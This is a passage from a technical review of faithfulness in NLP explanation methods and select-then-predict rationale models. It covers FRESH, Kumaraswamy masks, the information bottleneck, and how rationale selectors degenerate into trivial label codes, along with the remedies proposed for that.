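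The objection is stronger against UNIREX, which trains the classifier itself to do well on the test. In its two controls, a classifier trained to fit random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.171, and one trained to fit the words that people had *not* marked had 0.242. Both scored higher than the ordinary classifier with integrated gradients, which had 0.119. The classifier could not have learned to rely on random words in texts it had never seen. More likely, it learned to make less confident predictions whenever words were missing, which would also explain why sufficiency got worse in both cases. The full UNIREX versions improved on both scores, so this reaction alone cannot account for their results. But Hsia and colleagues showed that a classifier can improve both scores by detecting erased texts. Testing random tokens on the same UNIREX classifier would show how much of the gain depends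 on the chosen words.

Shapley value sampling, which needs no training, raises the same question. It adds tokens to a blank text in random order and credits each one with the change it causes in the classifier's output. Brinner and Zarrieß averaged these changes over 25 orders, which takes about 12,500 forward passes for a 500-token text. They called the method's lead unsurprising because its calculation closely resembles the two metrics.

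One alternative is to test methods without erasing anything. *B-cos LM* (2025) joins texts from different classes into one sequence and measures how much of the positive score for each class falls on the matching segment. The classifier reads only complete texts, and imitating erasure does not raise a method's score. However, the test assumes that the classifier used the matching segment, and it cannot show which words in that segment mattered.

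### Comparisons on newer classifiers

Aghababaei and colleagues needed word scores for a classifier that measures how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals, built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They compared integrated gradients with DeepLift and two variants of integrated gradients, on texts ranging from posts of up to five words to sentences from film reviews. They chose the original integrated gradients for its balance of accuracy and computation required.

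New methods usually do best in their own developers' tests. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports the best faithfulness on networks from BERT to Llama-2, but on the newer networks it compares its method only with others based on attention and activations, not with integrated gradients or LIME. *DeepFaith* (2025) reports that, across ten faithfulness metrics, its method ranked first on film reviews and tied with the best existing method on AG News. The older methods had no stable order. With the same type of network, feature ablation, which removes parts of the input to see what changes, had an average rank of 5.1 on film reviews and 8.5 on AG News.

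The compute required limits how thoroughly researchers can test large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses LIME and Kernel SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values, and measures faithfulness on only 200 texts per dataset. Both methods involve random sampling, so the paper averages each result over three runs. Gradients and attention remain standard baselines for large language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for instance, includes them in tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with tasks that include film reviews.

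Explanations do not clearly improve with model size. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, describe two earlier studies that disagree. One found that LIME became more faithful as a model grew from 22 to 304 million parameters, though not when measured by comprehensiveness. The other compared a model of 355 million parameters with one of 13 billion and found no clear effect of size, but the dataset and the scoring method mattered a great deal.

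Kamp and colleagues also tested the methods on data with no pattern to learn. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on randomly labelled texts of 20 tokens, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Over many such texts, an unbiased method should pick each position as the most important about equally often. None of the six methods did so with either network. On ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token, while integrated gradients were more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

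Some of this bias may come from the networks, but the methods must also contribute, because they disagreed about the same network. ModernBERT was not consistently less biased than BERT. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, both on the artificial texts and on real sentences about cause and effect. A user who compares several methods therefore has some reason to distrust a ranking that is very different from the rest, although agreement among the rest does not prove that they are faithful.

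## Training experiments with models that select text before they predict

When scoring methods disagree about which words a trained classifier relied on, nobody can look up the correct answer. Select-then-predict models remove part of this uncertainty because the developer knows exactly which words the predictor received. Training the selector is the hard part, because it usually has to learn from the labels alone which words to pass on.

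### The original model and its objective

The selector that Lei and colleagues designed reads the whole text and calculates a probability of selection for each word. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask z, a list with 1 for every word kept and 0 for every word dropped. The predictor receives only the kept words. Both modules learn by minimising the average of this cost over random masks:

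cost = (prediction − correct rating)² + λ₁ × Σ z_t + λ₂ × Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first sum counts the selected words. The second counts the places where a selection starts or stops, so it penalises broken-up selections.

In "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", the selection "truly superb" has two words and one break, because it runs to the end of the sentence. Selecting "thin" and "superb" also takes two words but makes three breaks. For beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ at twice that. With λ₁ at 0.0003, the penalties are 0.0012 and 0.0024, so "thin" and "superb" give a lower total loss than "truly superb" only if they reduce the squared error by more than 0.0012. A network that read complete reviews had an average squared error of about 0.009, on ratings scaled from 0 to 1.

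The reviews averaged 145 words and rated several aspects of each beer. These ratings were strongly correlated, so words about taste would have helped predict the rating for smell. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the correlation was weaker. On these, 96.3% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences that people had labelled as about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Picking the words with the most attention gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% respectively. The test is lenient, since any word in the right sentence counts. The data had to be filtered because a selector cannot determine from labels alone which of two correlated cues is the real evidence.

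### Getting gradients past a yes-or-no choice

Suppose the selector gives "superb" a probability of 0.60, and a cut-off of 0.5 turns this into a 1 in the mask. Raising the probability to 0.61 changes neither the mask nor the error, so the gradient is zero and the selector learns nothing. At exactly 0.5 the mask jumps between 0 and 1, and the gradient is undefined. In *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, Wu (2022) describes this as the central difficulty of training any network with a discrete choice in the middle. Averaging over all masks would avoid the problem, but a 145-word review has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, which is too many to enumerate.

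Lei and colleagues used a REINFORCE-style estimate, which needs only a few sampled masks:

gradient ≈ cost × gradient of log p(mask)

If a model selects a single word with probability p = 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 with the word and 0.4 without it, the average loss is 0.4 − 0.3p. The true gradient is therefore −0.3, and p should rise. A sample that includes the word gives a gradient estimate of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a sample that omits it gives −0.4/0.5 = −0.8. The two estimates average to −0.3, but both are far off and the first has the wrong sign. The estimates are noisier for a long text because all the words in a mask share one loss.

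The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the hard choice with a smooth one:

mask value = sigmoid((s + g) / τ)

Here s is the selector's score for keeping the word minus its score for dropping it, g is random noise, and τ is the temperature. If s + g is 0.5, the mask value is 0.52 at a temperature of 5 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. High temperatures give steady gradients but blurred masks, so developers usually lower the temperature during training. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) lowers it from 5 to 0.1. A mask value of 0.52 lets about half of a word through to the predictor. The "straight-through" version prevents this by rounding the mask before it reaches the predictor and calculating the gradient as if it had not been rounded. Wu notes that such gradients are biased but work well in practice.

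Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted mask values that are often exactly 0 or 1 but still allow gradients. They drew each value from a stretched and clipped Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b, that the selector calculates for each word. With u a random number between 0 and 1, the steps are:

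1. k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which lies between 0 and 1
2. t = −0.1 + 1.2k, which stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1
3. mask value = min(1, max(0, t)), which clips it back

When a and b are both 0.5, u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06 and a mask value of 0. With u = 0.5, t and the mask value are both 0.575, and with u = 0.9, t is 1.08 and the mask value is 1. About 16% of draws are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1. Because the randomness comes only from u, the formula yields a gradient for a and b whenever the mask value is between 0 and 1.

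The probability of an exact 0 also has a simple formula, so the expected length of the rationale is easy to calculate. Bastings and colleagues used this expected length to aim for a chosen selection rate, with a penalty weight that adjusts automatically during training, whereas Lei and colleagues had to find λ₁ by trial and error. When both models selected the same share of text, the new model reached 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8% on the three beer aspects, compared with 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% for Bastings and colleagues' reimplementation of the original. One drawback is that a mask value between 0 and 1 can remain at test time, so the predictor receives that word at partial strength.

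### FRESH: training the two modules separately

Jain and colleagues avoided the gradient problem by not training the modules together. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score every token, by attention or by gradients.
2. Turn the scores into a rationale, either the k highest-scoring tokens or the best run of k tokens.
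3. Train a new classifier on the rationales alone, with the original labels.

The scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because users see only the new classifier's predictions. Jain and colleagues also tried training a separate selector to imitate the rationales from step 2. This did not improve results by itself, but it let them mix in human rationales, which helped slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC.

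The experiments compared FRESH with the original model, using BERT-type networks for both. For the best variant of each method, the table gives the mean macro F1 over five random seeds, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Dataset | Average words | Rationale | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20%, about 3 words | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) |
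| AG News | 30 | 20%, 6 words | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20%, 59 words | 0.68 | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 349 | 10%, 35 words | 0.73 | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) |
| Movie Reviews | 728 | 30%, 218 words | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) |

FRESH was more accurate on four of the five datasets and usually varied less, though its scores on Evidence Inference still ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. It also needed no search for penalty weights, whereas Jain and colleagues tried 20 settings per dataset for the original model. The original model often degenerated, selecting either everything or nothing, and the researchers cut its selections to the fixed length at test time. A predictor trained on whole texts would then receive only a fifth of each text, which may explain some of the model's low scores.

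The Kumaraswamy model did even worse, with a mean of 0.60 on SST and scores from 0.18 to 0.78 on AG News. Jain and colleagues suspect that setting word representations to zero disrupts BERT, especially because they retrained only its top two layers. Bastings and colleagues had used recurrent networks, so combining the model with BERT may have caused the poor results.

Jain and colleagues also showed rationales from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC passages to three people each. The readers guessed the label and rated how easy the text was to read on a scale of 1 to 5.

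| Source of rationale | Film reviews: correct labels | Film reviews: readability | MultiRC: correct labels | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH, one span | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, one span | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, scattered words | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
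| Random span | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random scattered words | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

People found spans easier to read than scattered words, whatever the source of the rationale. But a random span was enough for them to classify 84% of the film reviews correctly, probably because almost any 200 words of a review reveal the verdict. On MultiRC, FRESH's spans helped people classify only four more texts in 100 than random spans did. These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

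### The information bottleneck and human supervision

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, selected whole sentences and used Gumbel-softmax, having found REINFORCE unstable. Their starting point is the information bottleneck, the principle that a good summary should hold as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. In practice they minimise:

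−log p(correct label | selected sentences) + β × Σ KL(p_j ‖ π)

Here p_j is the probability of selecting sentence j, π is a target such as 0.2, and the KL term measures how far p_j is from the target. With π at 0.2, the term is 0 for a probability of 0.2, 1.15 for 0.9 and 0.18 for 0.01. A high selection probability therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves predictions enough to offset the larger penalty. Unlike the penalty in the original model, the KL term also discourages selecting too little.

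With a small π, the bottleneck is in effect a target for length, and its KL term does not measure how much information the selected sentences contain. Paranjape and colleagues point out that a mask that keeps every sentence is independent of the text and yet keeps all of its information. A small π rules out such a mask.

They compared this model with their own version of ERASER's BERT pipeline, which learns from human rationales what to select. They also tried a version of their model that replaced the KL term with human rationales for 25% of the training texts. The scores are weighted F1.

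| Dataset | Target share of sentences | Full text | Human evidence only | Bottleneck, labels only | With 25% of human rationales | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 91.8 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 85.0 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 76.6 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 63.3 |
| Movie Reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 71.7 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 70.8 |

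On all five datasets, a model that read only the human evidence was more accurate than one that read the full text. Reading less text therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, and the losses in the other columns come mainly from selecting the wrong sentences. For example, in a negative review of the sequel to *Babe*, the bottleneck model selected sentences praising the original film and wrongly labelled the review positive. However, the human evidence may reveal some labels, because annotators knew them when they chose it.

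The pipeline has a large lead on Evidence Inference because Paranjape and colleagues' own models could read only one passage of each article, chosen by word overlap with the question, and just 51.8% of these passages contained the marked evidence. The pipeline also used a version of BERT trained on scientific text.

*Why do you think that?* (2020) argues for a model that learns from labels alone to pick the best evidence in a document, because human rationales are expensive and can hide what the model would otherwise have learned. It argues that only a model free to choose its own evidence can reveal misleading patterns in a dataset. Dai and Goebel imagine a selector that picks out a hospital's name as the reason for a cancer diagnosis, because patients at that hospital often had cancer. That rationale is implausible but useful, since a reader who sees it knows not to trust the prediction.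 A selector trained to copy doctors' highlights would probably have picked out the symptoms instead.

### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

The guarantee covers only the predictor, but the label depends on both the selector and the predictor. As in the invented review of the film about Iran, a word that is never passed to the predictor can still change the label by affecting which text the selector chooses.

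*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that contains a complete sentiment classifier. If that classifier classifies the text as positive, the selector passes on the first word, and otherwise the first two words. The predictor only has to count them. For "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", the rationale would be "The". The guarantee that the predictor saw nothing else would hold, but the rationale would not explain why the text was classified as positive.

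Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two versions of the problem. In a "Trojan explanation", the rationale carries information that readers do not notice, such as its length or position. With a "dominant selector", the selector predicts the label from one part of the text and passes on a different part that will produce the same label, as in the Iran example.

Design choices can close some of these channels. If the number of selected words is fixed, the selector cannot pass information to the predictor through that number. It can still do so through the words' positions if the predictor's input preserves them, as in Dai and Goebel's model, which replaces unselected words with zeros instead of removing them.

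FRESH goes further, because its selector never adapts to its predictor. But its first classifier was trained on the labels, and its scores reflect how it interpreted the whole text. If it classifies the review of the thin plot and superb acting as negative, it may rank "thin" first, and the second classifier, given only "thin", will also predict "negative". The rationale then explains why the second classifier chose "negative" but not why "thin" was selected over "superb". Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why it selected a particular rationale, or how the predictor used it.

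*This Reads Like That* (2023) describes Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to reverse the order. The model first classifies the full text, then builds up a rationale until the rationale alone leads to the same label. They openly give up the claim that the rest of the text had no influence, but the rationale has passed a sufficiency test. Another set of words might pass it too.

### Architectures from 2025 and 2026

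In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) also let the classifier read the whole text. Their rationalised transformer predictor (RTP) is a single network that outputs a label and, for each class, a mask value for every token. As in their earlier method MaRC, they train the masks by blending the text with blank tokens and testing the kept and removed parts on the classifier. They do not train the network to classify these blended texts better, so the masks have to fit the classifier.

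The experiments tested RTP on film reviews and on matching 954 scientific abstracts about invasive species to ten hypotheses. Each table cell gives the F1 score for labels, then comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). The three-module model adds a second predictor that predicts the label from the unselected words.

| Model | Film reviews | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|
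| Ordinary classifier with Shapley values | 0.965 / 0.827 / −0.029 | 0.776 / 0.587 / −0.012 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.930 / 0.210 / −0.024 | 0.753 / 0.367 / −0.052 |
| Three modules | 0.955 / 0.354 / 0.003 | 0.703 / 0.472 / 0.017 |
| RTP | 0.975 / 0.851 / −0.029 | 0.777 / 0.697 / 0.088 |

RTP lost no accuracy, and its rationales were by far the most comprehensive among the models that produce their own. The gap may be smaller than it looks, partly because RTP's training objective closely resembles the two metrics. Both metrics also start from the predictor's confidence on the full text, and an ordinary select-then-predict predictor is not trained on full texts. On the abstracts, RTP's sufficiency was worse than the two-module model's.

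*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) applied selection to very long inputs. It cuts a text into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and encodes each one separately. In its main version, every excerpt gets a score for every class, and the text's score for a class is the highest that any excerpt received. Only these highest-scoring excerpts affect the gradient, so the program can find them in a first pass that stores nothing for training, then run a second pass on them alone. This keeps memory use low even for inputs of nearly a million tokens. The second pass uses Gumbel-softmax so that gradients can pass through the selection step.

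The design also addresses part of the objection to faithfulness by construction. Each excerpt's score depends only on its own words, and the model selects an excerpt by the same score that decides the label, so no hidden decision can precede the selection. The other excerpts affect the result only because they score lower. But a reader doesn't know which words within the 256 tokens mattered, and Cadigan and colleagues used integrated gradients for that.

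MIL-BERT works best when a short passage is enough to determine the label. On collections of celebrities' tweets averaging 77,000 tokens, it beat the previous best system at predicting gender (macro F1 of 0.783 against 0.726) and occupation (0.549 against 0.515). It did worse on age (0.571 against 0.618) and fame (0.430 against 0.551). Cadigan and colleagues attribute this to the evidence being spread over many tweets.

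Dai and Goebel found that small networks lose more accuracy than large ones when they have to select text before predicting. On IMDB film reviews cut to 256 tokens, with a selection target of 10%, accuracy fell from 0.914 to 0.912 for the standard BERT, from 0.889 to 0.881 for a small version and from 0.877 to 0.863 for an even smaller one. They then trained the two small models to imitate a large model's selections and predictions as well as to fit the labels. Accuracy rose to 0.906 and 0.892, higher than the same networks had achieved on the full text. However, the full-text versions had no teacher, so the comparison does not show that the rationales caused the gain. Dai and Goebel expect imitation to keep small models from developing their own codes for the labels, but if the teacher's selections encode the labels, its students may learn that code.

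### What selection costs on short and long inputs

Sentiment in film reviews is the closest these experiments come to testing one task at several text lengths. FRESH lost nine points on SST sentences, where it selected 20% of the text, or about three words. On full reviews it selected 218 words and lost one point, and Dai and Goebel's standard BERT lost only 0.2 points with about 26 tokens. The models differ, but the results suggest that the number of words selected matters more than the percentage. Bastings and colleagues' results fit this. On a harder version of SST with five labels, their model selected about 40% of each sentence, or seven words, and scored 45.8%, compared with 47.4% for the full text.

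Selecting text can still lower scores on longer inputs. On Evidence Inference abstracts, FRESH lost five points when it kept 35 words, more than it lost on film reviews, probably because the result for a given outcome may appear in only one sentence. The one-point loss on MultiRC is hard to interpret because the predictor always saw the full question and candidate answer, and it scored only 0.68 even with the whole passage.

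Fixing the ratio in advance can exclude necessary words from a 17-word sentence, such as the "not" in "not very funny". In a 728-word review, a 30% ratio forces the selector to select 218 words even if one sentence contains the verdict, and the reader can't tell which of those words the predictor used. Jain and colleagues instead set one budget for the whole dataset and let the rationale's length vary between texts. This was never significantly better than a fixed ratio for each text, and it lowered F1 by up to 0.043 for spans on AG News.

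A model penalized only for exceeding the target length can select too little text. When Paranjape and colleagues tested such a penalty on BoolQ with a target of 20% of the sentences, the model selected 4%, while their own model selected 22%. On FEVER, raising the target improved accuracy but reduced agreement with the evidence marked by humans.

MIL-BERT limits the number of excerpts instead of the ratio. Its occupation model selects at most eight excerpts, or 2,048 tokens, which is under 3% of an average tweet collection. On a set of newsgroup messages averaging 355 tokens, MIL-BERT may select up to 20 excerpts, which usually cover the whole message.

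## Controlled experiments on why accurate models select the wrong evidence

A select-then-predict model can label a review correctly using a rationale unrelated to the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a review describes a beer as "murky" with a "low head". The review's label for appearance is positive, and the predictor output "positive" even though the selector had picked only a full stop. Liu and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

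*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) named the failure degeneration. Its hypothetical example is a selector that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The word's position reveals the label, so the rationale is short and sufficient but explains nothing. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar code that uses a comma for negative texts and a full stop for positive ones.

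A sufficiency test on the predictor would not expose such a code, because for this predictor the full stop really is enough.

Codes can also be less obvious. Yu and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model on the parts of beer reviews that discuss appearance, and penalised rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. In one positive review, the model selected "dark-brown/black color" and ignored "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal positive reviews and others to signal negative ones. The model was 76.4% accurate on new reviews, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read everything, so the code did not generalise well. This example is less clear than the full stop because a beer's colour may affect whether drinkers like its appearance.

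### How a full stop comes to mean "positive"

Suppose a training set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every review contains both a full stop and a comma. Neither mark is related to the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick the full stop more often in positive reviews:

| Selected token | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 60 | 20 | 75% |
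| Comma | 40 | 80 | 33% |

The predictor receives only the selected token, so it learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.75 when that token is a full stop and 0.33 when it is a comma. It now classifies 140 of the 200 reviews correctly.

The next updates to the selector increase the imbalance. In a positive review, the loss is −log 0.33 = 1.10 if the selector picks the comma and only 0.29 if it picks the full stop. In a negative review, the loss is 1.39 for the full stop and 0.41 for the comma. Training therefore makes the selector more likely to pick full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones. If the selector reaches the point where it always does this, the predictor is right every time, and switching to words like "beautiful" would bring no improvement.

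### Why the training objective does not prevent this

Most select-then-predict models aim to maximise the mutual information between the rationale Z and the label Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading the rationale, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In practice, developers minimise the predictor's average loss, which approximates H(Y | Z).

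In the example, H(Y) is 0.693. Every review contains a full stop, so its presence carries no information about the label. But the selected tokens reduce the uncertainty to 0.607, so their mutual information with the label is 0.086. Once the code is perfect, the mutual information is 0.693, the highest possible value.

This happens because the predictor learns from pairs that a particular selector, g, has produced. It estimates P(Y | Z, g), and developers treat the result as P(Y | Z). Bayes' rule gives the difference:

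P(positive | full stop, g) = P(g selects full stop | positive) × P(positive) / P(g selects full stop)

With the numbers above, this is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75. It equals 0.5 only if g selects the full stop equally often in both classes, which the objective doesn't require. The label and the token are independent in the reviews, but they can be dependent given g, because g chooses the token after reading text that depends on the label.

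Liu and colleagues add that training itself creates a dependence between the selected token and the label. Each update changes the selector's parameters according to both, so the parameters are a common effect of the two, and conditioning on a common effect can make independent causes dependent.

### The random-fragment experiment

Liu and colleagues tested how readily a predictor learns from meaningless text. They removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so it selected a random 10% of each beer review. They then trained one predictor on these fragments and another on full reviews, both to predict aroma ratings. The fragment predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to the full-text predictor's accuracy. But given the same fragments, the full-text predictor was right only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

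They concluded that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the fragment predictor had learned trivial patterns. The predictor also did poorly on validation reviews, as expected if those patterns were accidental.

The 58% probably understates how much the fragments reveal, because the full-text predictor was never trained on fragments. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on beer appearance, a predictor trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for full reviews.

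The experiment is also better evidence of overfitting than of the correlation in the derivation, because a selector that ignores sentiment creates only chance correlations, which disappear on new reviews. The result does show that the predictor will learn from almost any difference between the classes, which is necessary for a selector to establish a code.

A more direct test starts with a selector that already signals the label through its choice of tokens. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used beer reviews labelled for palate, the feel of the beer in the mouth. They first trained the selector to pick a review's first token for one label and not for the other. They stopped when this signal matched the label in a chosen share of cases, then trained the selector and predictor together as usual. They did the same with their own model, in which the selector and predictor share an encoder,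 the part of the network that turns words into numbers.

| Accuracy of the initial code | Basic model: label accuracy | Basic model: token F1 | Shared encoder: label accuracy | Shared encoder: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 90.0% | 65.5 | 89.7% | 67.0 |
| 62–63% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 66–67% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| 71% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| 76% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

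With the strongest initial code, the basic model lost only 2.4 points of label accuracy, but its token F1 fell from 65.5 to 8.8. Further training did not remove the code. Because the researchers introduced the code themselves, the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces one.

### An attacker that searches for codes

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* addresses this by adding a third module, an attacker, which selects tokens to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can trigger the wrong label by selecting a full stop from a negative review, but it can't do this if the predictor relies on words that occur only in positive reviews.

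Training alternates between the attacker and the other two modules. The attacker minimises:

−log p(wrong label | attacker's tokens)

The predictor minimises:

−log p(correct label | rationale) − ½ log p(positive | attacker's tokens) − ½ log p(negative | attacker's tokens)

The last two terms train the predictor to treat the attacker's tokens as uninformative. Their sum is 1.20 if the predictor assigns "positive" a probability of 0.9 when it sees the attacker's full stop, and falls to its minimum of 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. The selector still learns only from the first term.

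One worry is that the attacker will pick real evidence, such as a word of praise in a mostly negative review. Liu and colleagues calculated what the predictor would then learn. If the selector picks the praise in a share P₁ of positive reviews and the attacker picks it in a share P₂ of negative ones, the predictor settles at:

p(positive | praise) = 1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

With P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.3, the probability is 0.875. It is at least 0.75 whenever P₁ ≥ P₂, so real evidence keeps its meaning.

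The same formula applies to the full stop. If the selector picks it in every positive review and the attacker picks it in every negative one, the probability is 0.75. This is still above 0.5, so the full stop remains useful to the selector. But its loss is now 0.29, compared with 0.13 for the praise, so the selector would lower its loss by switching to the praise.

To test whether ordinary predictors learn trivial patterns, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alongside the basic model without giving the predictor the instruction. The attacker succeeded on a large majority of beer reviews. With the instruction, its success rate fell to about 50%, which is unsurprising because the instruction trains the predictor to resist this attacker. Some successful attacks may have used real sentiment rather than trivial patterns, such as a complaint about taste in a review with a positive label for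 appearance.

In nine tests on beer reviews, covering three aspects at three rationale lengths, adding the attacker raised the basic model's token F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points, with an average of 4.4. Adding the attacker to the shared-encoder model also raised F1, by up to 6.9 points. But all the text experiments used a single random seed, and rationale quality varies widely between seeds.

The hotel results show why this matters. The 2025 paper took its scores for the basic model from the *FR* paper. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, had since run the basic model with five seeds on the same hotel datasets, also selecting about 10% of the text. These are the token F1 scores:

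| Hotel aspect | Basic model, score used in 2025 | With attacker, one seed | Basic model, mean of five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 51.4 |
| Service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| Cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 |

The gains shrink from 4.6, 13.6 and 4.8 points to 0.3, 4.0 and 0.8 when measured against the five-seed means. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) then ran the attacker method itself with five seeds on two beer and two hotel datasets, and it beat the basic model by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. On beer aroma, though, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 10.4 to 2.5 points, so the attacker may mainly prevent occasional bad runs. All of these papers come from the same research group, so the smaller gains don't reflect a rival's failure to reproduce a result.

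### Earlier remedies

Yu and colleagues addressed this with a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training penalizes the selector unless the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's by a set margin. If the selector picks only a full stop, "huge tan head" remains in the complement, and the complement predictor can use it to predict the label.

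They also tested a selector that receives the label to justify from a full-text classifier. On reviews of appearance alone, this raised accuracy from 81.4% to 87.0%, almost the same as with the full text. However, a separate predictor was 85.8% accurate on the unselected words, so the selector had missed most of the evidence. Adding the complement predictor to training lowered accuracy on the unselected words to 73.6% and the main predictor's accuracy to 85.3%. The method reduced degeneration, but a predictor could still infer many of the labels from the unselected words.

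The class-wise method of Chang and colleagues had already used a comparable attacker, a second selector that tries to find similar-looking evidence for a label in texts that do not have that label. The second selector can easily find a matching full stop, so the main selector does better by choosing words that are harder to find in the other class.

Other remedies try to keep the predictor from overfitting to early, nearly random selections. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" dilemma, because the selector depends on useful feedback from the predictor and the predictor depends on useful selections. In the *FR* experiments, the predictor learned faster than the selector, and on beer aroma the rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) develops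 the use of unequal learning rates into a separate method and relates it to Lipschitz continuity, which limits how sharply a function's output can change with its input.

Sharing an encoder also ties the two learning speeds together. Because the shared encoder processes full reviews for the selector, it is less able to give meaningless tokens a special meaning for the predictor. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly trained model, all uninformative rationales lead to the same prediction. Real models are not perfectly trained, and in the test with an initial code, the shared encoder reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

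Two other methods give the predictor information from the full text. One trains it to match the outputs and internal representations of a full-text classifier, and the other trains it to agree with a second predictor that receives every word at partial weight. In the *FR* paper's comparison, on hotel service, they scored 43.3 and 37.2 in token F1, respectively, above the basic model's 33.5. On beer palate, they scored 52.0 and 57.4, below its 65.5. *FR*'s shared encoder beat both methods on all six datasets, although its developers ran the comparison.

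### Why a selector can still hide its decision

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* argues that a complement predictor cannot rule out a hidden code. In its example, a selector signals the label by passing on either the first word of a review or the first two. The selector could also pass on every relevant word, which would leave no evidence in the complement. The predictor that reads the rationale could still ignore the relevant words and rely on the code. The extra words would make the rationale look more reasonable and the code harder to notice.

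In a subtler version, the selector classifies the text and then passes on the three words that best match its prediction. The attacker could probably expose the code that uses the first words, since it can pick one or two words from any text. It would have more trouble with this version, because the selected words are real signs of sentiment.

The paper also tested whether people can understand a selector from its behaviour. It replaced single words in film review sentences with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selected words changed in 33.5% of cases for the model by Bastings and colleagues and in 22.6% for the one by Lei and colleagues. In the Bastings model, over 70% of the changes affected a word other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the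 original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

These results show that the selectors are unstable and hard to predict, but not that they use a code. A selector with no firm preference between two neutral words would also be unstable.

### Cues that were already in the data

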